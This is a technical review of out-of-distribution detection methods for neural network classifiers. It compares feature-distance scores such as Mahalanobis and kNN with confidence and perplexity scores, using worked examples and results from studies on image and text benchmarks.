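Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, and this network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs as out-of-distribution, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

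Li and colleagues then estimated this overlap in larger networks. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both, and tested it on unseen features. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle should do better than any practical score. Even so, it couldn't cleanly separate the harder OOD collections. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score "irreducible error".

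The name "oracle" is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate two groups with a flat boundary. If OOD features surrounded the ID features on all sides, no flat boundary would separate them, but a distance score could. The oracle therefore estimates the overlap rather than setting a strict limit. The dogs and cats example is more convincing because their features visibly overlap.

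One remedy is to limit how much a network can compress differences between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires that for any two inputs x₁ and x₂

K_L × d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d_I(x₁, x₂)

Here f(x) is the input's features, d_I and d_F are distances between inputs and between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left side stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the right side stops tiny changes in the input from changing the features a lot.

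*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce feature collapse. Most of the benefit came from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry information forward. Training the network to reconstruct its input from its features didn't prevent collapse, and some features that don't help classification still disappeared completely.

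How well the constraint works depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. If it is measured by comparing pixels, an image of a dog may be closer to some cat images than those cat images are to each other. The constraint would then keep the dog's features from being identical to a cat's, but it wouldn't push them outside the range of cat features.

### Useful signals lost among many dimensions

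A distance that sums over all feature dimensions can hide the difference between ID and OOD inputs, even when some features separate them well. Suppose OOD inputs lie 4 standard deviations from the class mean in one direction and resemble ID inputs in every other. A detector that used only this direction would have an AUROC of about 0.995.

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds the squared displacements in all directions, measured in standard deviations, so a displacement of 4 in one direction adds 4², or 16. If there are 768 features, as in many transformers, and they fit the Gaussian model, the squared distance of in-distribution inputs averages 768 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. An increase of 16 is less than half a standard deviation, so the AUROC is only about 0.61. With 100 features, it would be about 0.77.

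Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs. OOD images lay clearly further out than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, ID and OOD images had similar distances, but those distances made up a large part of the total. Switching to the relative score mostly cancelled their contribution and raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. In a simulation where only one dimension separated the two groups, the relative score raised the AUROC from 83.1% to 100%.

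More training can make the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In a classifier of DNA sequences, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis score improved during training and finished at 69.0%.

The relative score helped most with networks that were pre-trained on large general datasets but not fine-tuned on the ID classes. With features from the language model BERT, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar types of user request from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning on the known types, the ordinary score reached 97.9% and the relative score 97.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate the classes, leaving little noise for the relative score to cancel.

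### The useful directions depend on the OOD data

It would be easy to discard the irrelevant directions if they were always the same ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the opposite pattern to Ren and colleagues when they tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers. They split its 512 directions into the nine with the largest variance and the other 503:

| Directions used | Accuracy at classifying CIFAR-10 | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
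|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.1% |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The directions that were almost useless for classification contained nearly all the information needed to detect house numbers. The distance to the overall centre of the training data, which uses no class labels, also had an AUROC of 93.9%. The relative score subtracts this distance, MD₀, so it may discard the signal that works best on images as different as these.

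Li and colleagues measured how much a detector loses without information about which directions matter. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, they found the main directions of variation in the combined features and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average compared with using all the features. On the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

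Both the directions and the number to keep were chosen using the OOD data, which a real detector wouldn't have. On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of its images but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs much worse. The relative score and the hybrid score ViM gave little or no improvement over ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the transformers.

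Even the basic idea of scaling by variance can help or hurt. Scaling helped on house numbers, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Euclidean distance, which omits this scaling, had an AUROC of only 89.3%. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, even though the resulting Gaussians fitted the ID features less well.

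Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives it length 1. They choose β for each network using only ID data, based on how many directions the features vary in locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. This reduced the average FPR95 slightly, from 36.0% at β = 1 to 35.3%.

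How well Mahalanobis distance works on brain recordings also depends on the type of change. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), it detected resampled recordings, shuffled channels and a changed reference electrode better than scores computed from the network's predictions. It did worse than guessing on recordings put through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. This means the filtered recordings tended to lie closer to the class means than ordinary recordings did.

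### When the separating directions have low variance

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, offer a theorem about why distance scores fail for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. Images in every class look like microscope slides, so that look doesn't help tell the classes apart, and training tends to discard it. The features then vary almost entirely within a small "class subspace", the few directions that separate the classes. A satellite photograph may differ from the slides mainly in directions that the network has suppressed.

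The theorem and its proof assume that:

- the differences between ID and OOD features lie mainly in directions where ID features have very low variance;
- within the class subspace, ID and OOD features differ by at most a small amount ε;
- both ID and OOD features have an average squared size of at most τ² outside the class subspace.

It concludes that the kNN scores of the two groups are nearly the same:

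W₁(ID scores, OOD scores) ≤ Lε + 4Lτ², with L ≤ 1

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount we would have to move the scores in one group to match those in the other. When the features change, a kNN distance changes by at most the same amount. So if ID and OOD features nearly match inside the class subspace and are both tiny outside it, their scores must be similar.

The theorem's idea is sound, but its formula is wrong. Suppose all ID images lie exactly at one of two widely separated class means, and each OOD image lies 0.1 to one side of a mean, outside the class subspace. The kNN scores are 0 for ID and 0.1 for OOD, so W₁ is 0.1. With ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, however, the theorem's upper limit is 0.04. The first step of the proof supports a limit proportional to τ, but the theorem uses τ², which is smaller when τ is small.

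Detection can be perfect even when ID and OOD scores are similar. In this example, every OOD image scores higher than every ID image, so the AUROC is 1. Detection suffers only if the variation among ID scores is large compared with the gap between ID and OOD scores.

Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that Mahalanobis distance fails too, even though dividing by a low variance should magnify displacements outside the class subspace. They reason that software usually adds a small constant λ to every variance to keep the calculation stable. A squared displacement of s² outside the class subspace can then add at most s²/λ to the score. For a displacement of 0.1, this limit is 1 if λ is 0.01, but 100 if λ is 0.0001. Their argument therefore requires λ to be large enough and OOD features to have only small components outside the class subspace.

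Their experiments support the claim that the features are compressed, but not that detection fails completely. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on eight single-domain collections. In six of these, the effective number of directions was close to the number of classes. For colon tissue, with six training classes, it was 5.2.

They then measured the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, which reverses the roles of ID and OOD images in the usual FPR95. When the OOD images came from other domains, this share averaged 25.6% for Mahalanobis distance, 35.0% for kNN and 51.3% for MSP. Mahalanobis distance was the best of the eight scores they tried, probably because OOD features aren't as small outside the class subspace as the theorem assumes. In 38 of 40 tests, OOD features were larger there than ID features. But when the OOD images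 were new classes from the same domain, Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 70.1% of ID images.

Further evidence comes from restoring the lost directions. During training, the network also learned to predict features from DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without labels. The targets were only the features that don't separate the classes. This reduced the Mahalanobis error from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new classes.

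### Unusual training examples

A distance score also depends on which training examples the input is compared with. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some training features lie far from the centre of the training set. In one dimension of an ImageNet network's features, these extreme features were closer on average to near-OOD images than to ID images. A near-OOD image can therefore score as in-distribution when it resembles a few unusual training examples.

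Their remedy limits the training features in each dimension:

1. Compute the mean of the dimension and each training example's distance from it.
2. Choose a cut-off distance that a set percentage of the examples fall within.
3. Move any value beyond the cut-off back to it.

For example, if the mean is 2 and the cut-off distance is 1.5, a value of 6 becomes 3.5. The input's own features don't change.

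On iNaturalist, which Liu, Wu and colleagues count as near-OOD, clipping reduced the FPR95 of kNN by 5.65 points from 30.4%. It helped a Mahalanobis-based score much less. The clipping percentage also needs tuning, because extreme values remain if it is too high and useful variation disappears if it is too low. Clipping can't help when an OOD image has the same features as typical training examples, as the dogs did in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

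## Why can the two signals disagree about the same input?

Confidence measures only how the known classes compare with one another, so it can disagree with feature distance even when the network has learned its task perfectly.

### Four points and two thresholds

Suppose a classifier has two-dimensional features and two equally common classes, left and right. The left class follows a Gaussian distribution centred on (−2, 0), and the right class follows one centred on (2, 0). Both distributions have a variance of 1 in each dimension and no correlation between them, so Mahalanobis distance is the same as straight-line distance.

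The log-odds are the logarithm of the right class's probability divided by the left class's. For a point (x₁, x₂), they equal half the squared distance to the left mean minus half the squared distance to the right mean:

½[(x₁ + 2)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 2)² + x₂²] = 4x₁

The second coordinate, x₂, cancels, so MSP depends only on x₁. It equals 1 / [1 + exp(−4|x₁|)], which is 0.5 when x₁ = 0 and 0.9997 when x₁ = 2.

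To accept about 95% of ID inputs, a detector based on distance to the nearest mean needs a threshold of about 2.4, and one based on MSP needs a threshold of about 0.85. Four points then give all four combinations of alarms:

| | Distance below 2.4 | Distance above 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **MSP above 0.85** | (2, 0): MSP 0.9997, distance 0. No alarm | (2, 6): MSP 0.9997, distance 6. Only distance raises an alarm |
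| **MSP below 0.85** | (0, 0): MSP 0.5, distance 2. Only MSP raises an alarm | (0, 6): MSP 0.5, distance 6.3. Both raise an alarm |

The point (0, 0) is ambiguous but not especially unusual, since the training data are 27% as dense there as at (2, 0). At (2, 6) the data are about 66 million times less dense than at (2, 0), yet the confidence is exactly the same at both points.

Both scores are calculated correctly, but whether an alarm is useful depends on which class the point came from, and the coordinates alone don't show this. If (2, 6) is an unusual member of the class the network predicted, the prediction is correct and the distance score raises a false alarm for failure detection. If the point belongs to a third class centred there, the prediction is wrong despite its high confidence, and only the distance score flags it.

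A point can also be far away along the first coordinate. At (10, 0), the distance is 8, and MSP is so close to 1 that a computer would normally round it to 1. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) found a related pattern in trained image networks. They estimated how far an image's features would have to move for the classifier to change its answer to each of the other classes. The average of these distances grew as features moved away from the mean of the training features, for both ID and OOD images. An OOD image far from the mean can therefore seem as clearly classified as an ID image closer to it.

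The proposed remedy divides the average by the distance from the training mean. In the example, this gives 2/2 = 1 at (2, 0) and 2/6.3 = 0.32 at (2, 6), so (2, 6) now stands out. But (10, 0) gets 10/10 = 1, the same as (2, 0), so it still looks normal.

### Why part of the input cancels

The second coordinate in the example is a simple case of something more general. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides an input into a semantic part, which carries patterns specific to the training data, and a background part, which carries general statistics. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses the same division to explain why detectors disagree, but defines the semantic part, s, as depending on the label and the background part, b, as not depending on it. In a film review, s might be the words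 that express an opinion, and b might be the length and formality of the text.

An ideal classifier computes p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(s, b | y) p(y) / p(s, b)

If s and b are independent, both overall and within each class, each joint probability splits into a product:

p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) / [p(s) p(b)]

Because the background doesn't depend on the label, p(b | y) equals p(b). These two terms cancel, leaving

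p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(y) / p(s) = p(y | s)

The density of the input, which measures how common inputs like it are, keeps both parts:

p(x) = p(s) p(b)

Changing only the background therefore does not affect any score based on p(y | x), including MSP and entropy, but it can make p(x) much smaller. In the four-point example, s is the first coordinate and b is the second.

This result concerns exact probabilities. A trained network approximates them only where it has training data, and nothing in its training forces it to ignore an unfamiliar background. Real confidence scores can therefore change with the background, though the derivation gives no reason to expect them to do so reliably.

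### When the two parts are not independent

Arora and colleagues' derivation assumes that s and b are independent overall and that b is independent of the label. Its second step also requires s and b to be independent within each class, which doesn't follow from those two assumptions.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, 20% of both positive and negative reviews are sarcastic, and a sarcastic reviewer always writes the opposite of what they mean. Knowing only whether a review is sarcastic doesn't help predict its label, and praise is equally common in sincere and sarcastic reviews, so both stated assumptions hold. But a review containing praise is always positive if sincere and always negative if sarcastic. An ideal classifier must therefore use the background (whether the review is sarcastic) as well as the wording, and p(b) no longer drops out of its answer.

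A more common problem is a background that predicts the label. If 90% of waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, 90% of landbirds appear against land, and the two classes are equally common, then water alone implies a 90% chance of a waterbird. An ideal classifier given a photograph of a lake with no visible bird should therefore assign a 90% probability to waterbird.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on such photographs and varied the share of birds shown against their matching background. They then tested the energy score on scenes of land and water without birds. FPR95 was 59.9% when the background carried no information about the label, 74.2% when 70% of the birds matched their background and 74.4% when 90% did. These are averages of four runs, with standard deviations of 12 to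 13 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The networks' predictions are clearer evidence that they used the background, since on average they labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

Feature distance did little better than MSP at detecting scenes without birds. With 70% of birds on their matching background, FPR95 on these scenes was 69.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 74.7% for MSP. On unrelated images, such as house numbers, it was 0.8% and 47.5%, respectively. The two signals therefore disagreed strongly about unrelated images, but both usually accepted the empty scenes, probably because the network had learned to use the background to recognise the classes.

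### A simulation with known probabilities

Arora and colleagues tested their argument on two simulated Gaussian classes in 200 dimensions. They could calculate p(y | x) and p(x) exactly, so training errors could not affect the results. The class means differed in the semantic dimensions but not in the background dimensions.

The semantic shift experiment used 40 semantic and 160 background dimensions and varied how many semantic features the OOD data shared with the training data. Confidence generally detected the shift better than density did, but both scores were nearly perfect when the two groups shared no semantic features and no better than chance when they shared all of them.

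The background shift moved both classes by the same amount along every background dimension. Larger shifts were easier to detect from density but no easier to detect from confidence, because the best classifier gives these dimensions a weight of zero.

A rough calculation with the same numbers of dimensions shows why each score outperforms the other where it does. Suppose the two class means are at +1 and −1 in each of the 40 semantic dimensions, and the variance is 1 in every dimension. A new class matches the first class in 20 of the semantic dimensions and lies at 0, midway between the two classes, in the other 20.

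- **Confidence:** The log-odds are twice the sum of the semantic coordinates. That sum averages 40 for the first class and 20 for the new one, with a standard deviation of 6.3 for both. Ranking inputs by their log-odds gives an AUROC of about 0.99.
- **Density:** The squared distance to the nearest class mean averages 200 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 20. The new class adds only 20 to it, so the AUROC is about 0.75.

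If the classes instead stay the same and all 160 background dimensions shift by 0.5, the squared distance rises by 160 × 0.25 = 40, which gives density an AUROC of about 0.90. The log-odds don't change, so the AUROC for confidence is exactly 0.5.

Density does poorly on the new class because of noise from irrelevant dimensions, which also weakens Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues had found this problem in DNA. They trained a generative model, which estimates p(x), on sequences from known bacteria and used it to detect new classes of bacteria, but the AUROC was only 0.626. The probability the model gave a sequence depended heavily on the share of its letters that were G or C, a background property, so a sequence from an unknown class could receive a high probability just because it had a common mix of letters.

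### Fourteen pairs of text collections

Arora and colleagues then compared the two kinds of score on real text. For confidence, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify the ID texts, and used its MSP. For density, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a model of similar size that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and used its perplexity:

perplexity = exp{−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})] / T}

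Here x₁ to x_T are the T tokens of the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A high perplexity means the text is surprising, which suggests that it is OOD. Dividing by T matters because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, and the researchers found that the probability without this division was very sensitive to length.

In two of the pairs, the OOD texts came from new classes. One pair used the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news as ID and the remaining 36 as OOD. The other used four of the 14 categories in DBPedia, a collection of text from Wikipedia, as ID and the remaining ten as OOD. In the other twelve pairs, the ID and OOD texts had a similar task but came from different sources. These were short film reviews (SST-2), longer film reviews (IMDB), reviews of businesses (Yelp), and three collections of sentence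 pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, Multi-NLI and RTE).

| ID texts | OOD texts | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 new classes | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 new classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
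| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | Multi-NLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE | Multi-NLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| Multi-NLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
| Multi-NLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

MSP did better on both pairs with new classes. On the unseen news categories, its AUROC was 78.9, against 60.2 for perplexity. All the news came from the same website, so its style varied little between categories. Even a simple word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached only 72.0.

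Perplexity did better than MSP on eleven of the twelve pairs with a new source. The clearest case is the move from SST-2 to Yelp, where perplexity had an AUROC of 98.7 and MSP had 57.5. MSP was close to chance because the classifier was usually right about Yelp reviews and confident in those predictions. The classifier's accuracy rose by 0.6 points to 94.4% on Yelp, so a failure detector should accept almost all of the reviews. Most of the reviews that perplexity flags would therefore be false alarms for failure detection.

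The same pattern appears across the twelve pairs. The correlation between the fall in accuracy and the detector's AUROC is about 0.75 for MSP and 0.29 for perplexity. This evidence is only suggestive because the twelve pairs reuse six collections.

In the one exception, from Multi-NLI to RTE, the task changes slightly along with the source, because Multi-NLI has three labels and RTE has two. It therefore isn't a pure background shift.

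Arora and colleagues also changed one part at a time. They added unrelated passages of 25 to 200 words to SST-2 reviews, from Wikipedia for the ID texts and from online comments for the OOD texts. Longer passages made the shift easier to detect with perplexity but had less effect on MSP. When they instead moved news categories from the ID set to the OOD set, ten at a time, MSP improved as more categories moved. Both scores performed poorly on most test sets built by hand or from templates to expose a classifier's weaknesses.

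### Perplexity is not a feature distance

Perplexity estimates how probable a text is, not how far its features lie from the training features, and it comes from a separate language model rather than the classifier. The experiment on the 14 pairs therefore compared confidence with density and didn't test a feature-distance score.

In the four-point example, the difference between density and distance hardly matters. Close to one class, the log density is a constant minus half the squared distance to the class mean, so the two rank points in nearly the same order. The analogy to a real network holds only if the network's features still contain the background information.

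Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested this directly. They measured Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning on the ID task, and compared it with MSP and GPT-2 perplexity. They used four pairs with the same classes but a different source, and four with new classes from the same source. The average AUROCs were:

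| Score | Different source | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance before fine-tuning | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 88.5 |

Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance, like perplexity, detects background shift (a change of source) better than new classes. After fine-tuning, it is better at detecting new classes, as MSP is. Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same results. The perplexity results therefore don't show that distance in a classifier's own features is the right tool for background shift.

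If fine-tuning removed the second coordinate in the four-point example, (2, 6) would have the same features as (2, 0), and neither score would flag it as out-of-distribution. Shrinking that coordinate wouldn't have this effect, because Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its variance.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning removes such information. As they trained RoBERTa on SST-2, its features became less useful for predicting a sentence's length or whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, and detection of IMDB reviews got worse. Length is an obvious way to tell the two datasets apart, since SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230.

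These declines might have coincided for some other reason, so the researchers also tried to preserve the original features. Training the final layer first and the rest of the network afterwards reduced the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on different sources from 81.0% to 60.3%. This supports their explanation, although the original features still did far better, at 29.9%. However, this training order worsened FPR95 on new classes, from 33.9% to 41.6%.

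### What larger models changed

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. Some of them changed when Arora and colleagues repeated two of their tests with models about three times as large. On the IMDB-to-Yelp test, the AUROC of MSP rose from 67.1 to 74.5, almost matching perplexity at 75.5. They suggest that this is because the larger classifier keeps some background features. On the unseen news categories, MSP still scored higher than perplexity, at 79.1 compared with 61.7.

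A larger model doesn't always improve detection. When Chen and colleagues switched to the larger RoBERTa, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance before fine-tuning worsened from 29.9% to 58.7% on inputs from different sources.

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The ID texts came from 20 Newsgroups (a collection of online discussion posts) and SST-2, and the OOD texts came from other tasks. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 with every model. A harder test used requests to a bank, with half of the request types as ID and the other half as OOD. On this test, AUROC rose between the smallest and largest models from 0.896 to 0.951 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.720 to 0.823 for MSP.

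The comparison before fine-tuning is unfair to MSP, because a model that hasn't learned the task often can't name the classes. Fine-tuning the smallest model narrowed the gap on the bank requests to 0.958 for distance and 0.936 for MSP, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached only 0.821 for distance and 0.670 for MSP. Distance therefore did better than confidence on new classes as well as on unrelated texts, which we wouldn't have expected from the contrast between perplexity and MSP. The unrelated texts differed in task as well as style, so these experiments don't include a case like SST-2 and Yelp, where only the source changes.

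Larger models didn't make raw density reliable either. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to separate newsgroup posts (ID) from short film reviews (OOD). The probability of the whole text had an AUROC of 0.008, so the model almost always rated the film reviews as more probable. The posts were much longer, and longer texts get lower probabilities.

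They corrected this by dividing the text's probability under the original model by its probability under the fine-tuned model. A high ratio suggests the text is OOD, because fine-tuning has made it relatively less probable. Text length and ordinary grammar affect both models in similar ways and mostly cancel. This raised the AUROC on the film reviews to 1.000. On new types of user request, the AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.993 in one collection and from 0.821 to 0.917 in another.

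In theory, a ratio is preferable because the best possible score for telling two known distributions apart is the ratio of their densities. Using p(x) alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible strings of characters, almost all of which are gibberish. Dividing p(x) by the original model's density instead assumes that OOD inputs look like ordinary language.

That assumption can also be wrong. Without using any examples of spam, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866 on spam text messages, compared with 0.960 for raw probability. Zhang and colleagues note that spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The original model also assigns these misspellings low probability, so dividing its probability by the fine-tuned model's cancels part of the evidence.

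## Which signal is better at finding new classes, and which at finding changed appearance?

On text, confidence was mostly better at detecting new classes, and density at detecting new sources. Image studies compare confidence with feature distance directly, but most OOD image collections differ from the training photographs in both class and source, so a detector can do well by responding to the source alone.

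### New classes from a familiar source

To limit this problem, Yang and colleagues took ImageNet-OOD's 31,807 photographs, which cover 637 classes, from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K also came from. The familiar and unfamiliar images were therefore collected in the same way.

Many classes in ImageNet-21K overlap with the known ones. To remove the overlap, the researchers started from WordNet, the database behind the class names, which arranges words in a tree from general to specific. They then did the following:

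1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and all their broader and narrower terms. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it overlaps with the known class "ice cream".
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains photographs of the known class "cattle", for example, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
3. They removed classes that a network could treat as a variety of a known group, like the cat in the example of dogs and vehicles.
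4. They inspected the remaining classes by eye and dropped those that people confuse with known ones. Violas look like violins, and nearly every photograph of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a known class.

The manual selection took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled photographs took another six. The resulting test is cleaner than earlier ones but narrower. It contains no unfamiliar animals or plants, although ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes. The last step also removed the new classes that are hardest to tell from known ones.

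### Nine scores on thirteen networks

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, which build their features by sliding small filters across the image. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the scores. OpenImage-O contains images of new classes from a different source. For failure detection, both images of new classes and misclassified photographs count as errors.

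| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

On ImageNet-OOD, MSP beats Mahalanobis distance by 15 points and nearest-neighbour distance by more than 20. The gaps are wider for failure detection, where nearest-neighbour distance does little better than guessing.

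The newer scores clearly improve on MSP only when the images also come from a different source. ViM leads MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but has no lead on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine scores reaches 80.7, less than a point above MSP. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, which seem to be more common in OpenImage-O. Some of ViM's apparent skill at finding new classes therefore came from how the images in that collection look.

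The maximum logit beats MSP slightly at finding new classes but loses to it at failure detection. To see why, we can split the new-class AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = a × (AUROC against correctly classified photographs) + (1 − a) × (AUROC against misclassified photographs)

Here a is the network's accuracy on familiar photographs. Yang and colleagues measured how well each score separates new classes from correctly classified photographs and from misclassified ones. The results were 86.9 and 54.7 for MSP, and 86.3 and 61.8 for the maximum logit. With an accuracy of 76%, the totals are 79.2 and 80.4. The maximum logit is slightly worse at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs. Its higher total comes entirely from rating misclassified photographs as familiar, when a failure detector should flag them.

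### Changed appearance and new classes in one test

A deployed system may receive images of familiar objects in an unfamiliar style as well as images of new objects. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a test in which changed images of known classes count as ID and ImageNet-OOD counts as OOD. The changed images came from ImageNet-C (photographs digitally corrupted, such as by blur or noise), ImageNet-R (artworks, toys, tattoos and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. A good new-class detector would accept all of these and still flag ImageNet-OOD.

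| Score | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

An AUROC of 26.3 means that nearest-neighbour distance was larger for a sketch of a known class than for a photograph of a new class in about 74% of pairs. On these networks, feature distance responds more strongly to changed appearance than to new classes. MSP's AUROC stays close to 50, so it can't separate the two kinds of change either, but it ranks pairs in the wrong order less often.

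Both detectors reject many images that the network classifies correctly. If we set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejects 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs, 42% of the correctly classified renditions and 54% of the correctly classified corrupted photographs. Mahalanobis distance rejects 59%, 80% and 92%, respectively.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar test with a different mixture of changed images. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 61.3 and ViM 64.7. The paper's own method, which focuses on whether the parts of an object form a consistent whole, reached 79.6.

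The renditions might be easier to detect because they look less like ImageNet-1K than the new classes do. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured visual distance with a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. They divided the renditions and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, and fitted a line for each dataset relating AUROC to distance. For energy, the line for renditions started about ten points higher than the one for new classes. ViM also responded more to renditions at the same distance, as did ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy. For MSP, the difference wasn't statistically significant. But networks misclassify renditions more often than ordinary photographs, so part of the stronger response may reflect errors rather than style.

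The zoomed ostrich avoids that problem because the classifier still labeled it correctly. The zoom lowered the picture's ViM rating. Under energy, the picture went from ranking above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images to ranking above 83.7% of them, and under ReAct it fell to ranking above 61.4%.

Yang and colleagues then tested the scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no training distribution, so every detector should have an AUROC near 50. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred photographs as OOD and to rate noisy photographs and renditions as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Simple properties such as sharpness can therefore shift a score even when the network has learned nothing.

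This check is fairer to logit-based scores than to feature-based ones. ViM, for instance, stores the main directions of variation in the training images' features. It can compare new images with these directions even when the network's weights are random, so flagging blur isn't necessarily a mistake, though rating noise as more familiar than real photographs is harder to justify.

### Near and far new classes

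Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about 20 scores on two kinds of network. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The familiar classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the broader categories of CIFAR-100, or TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

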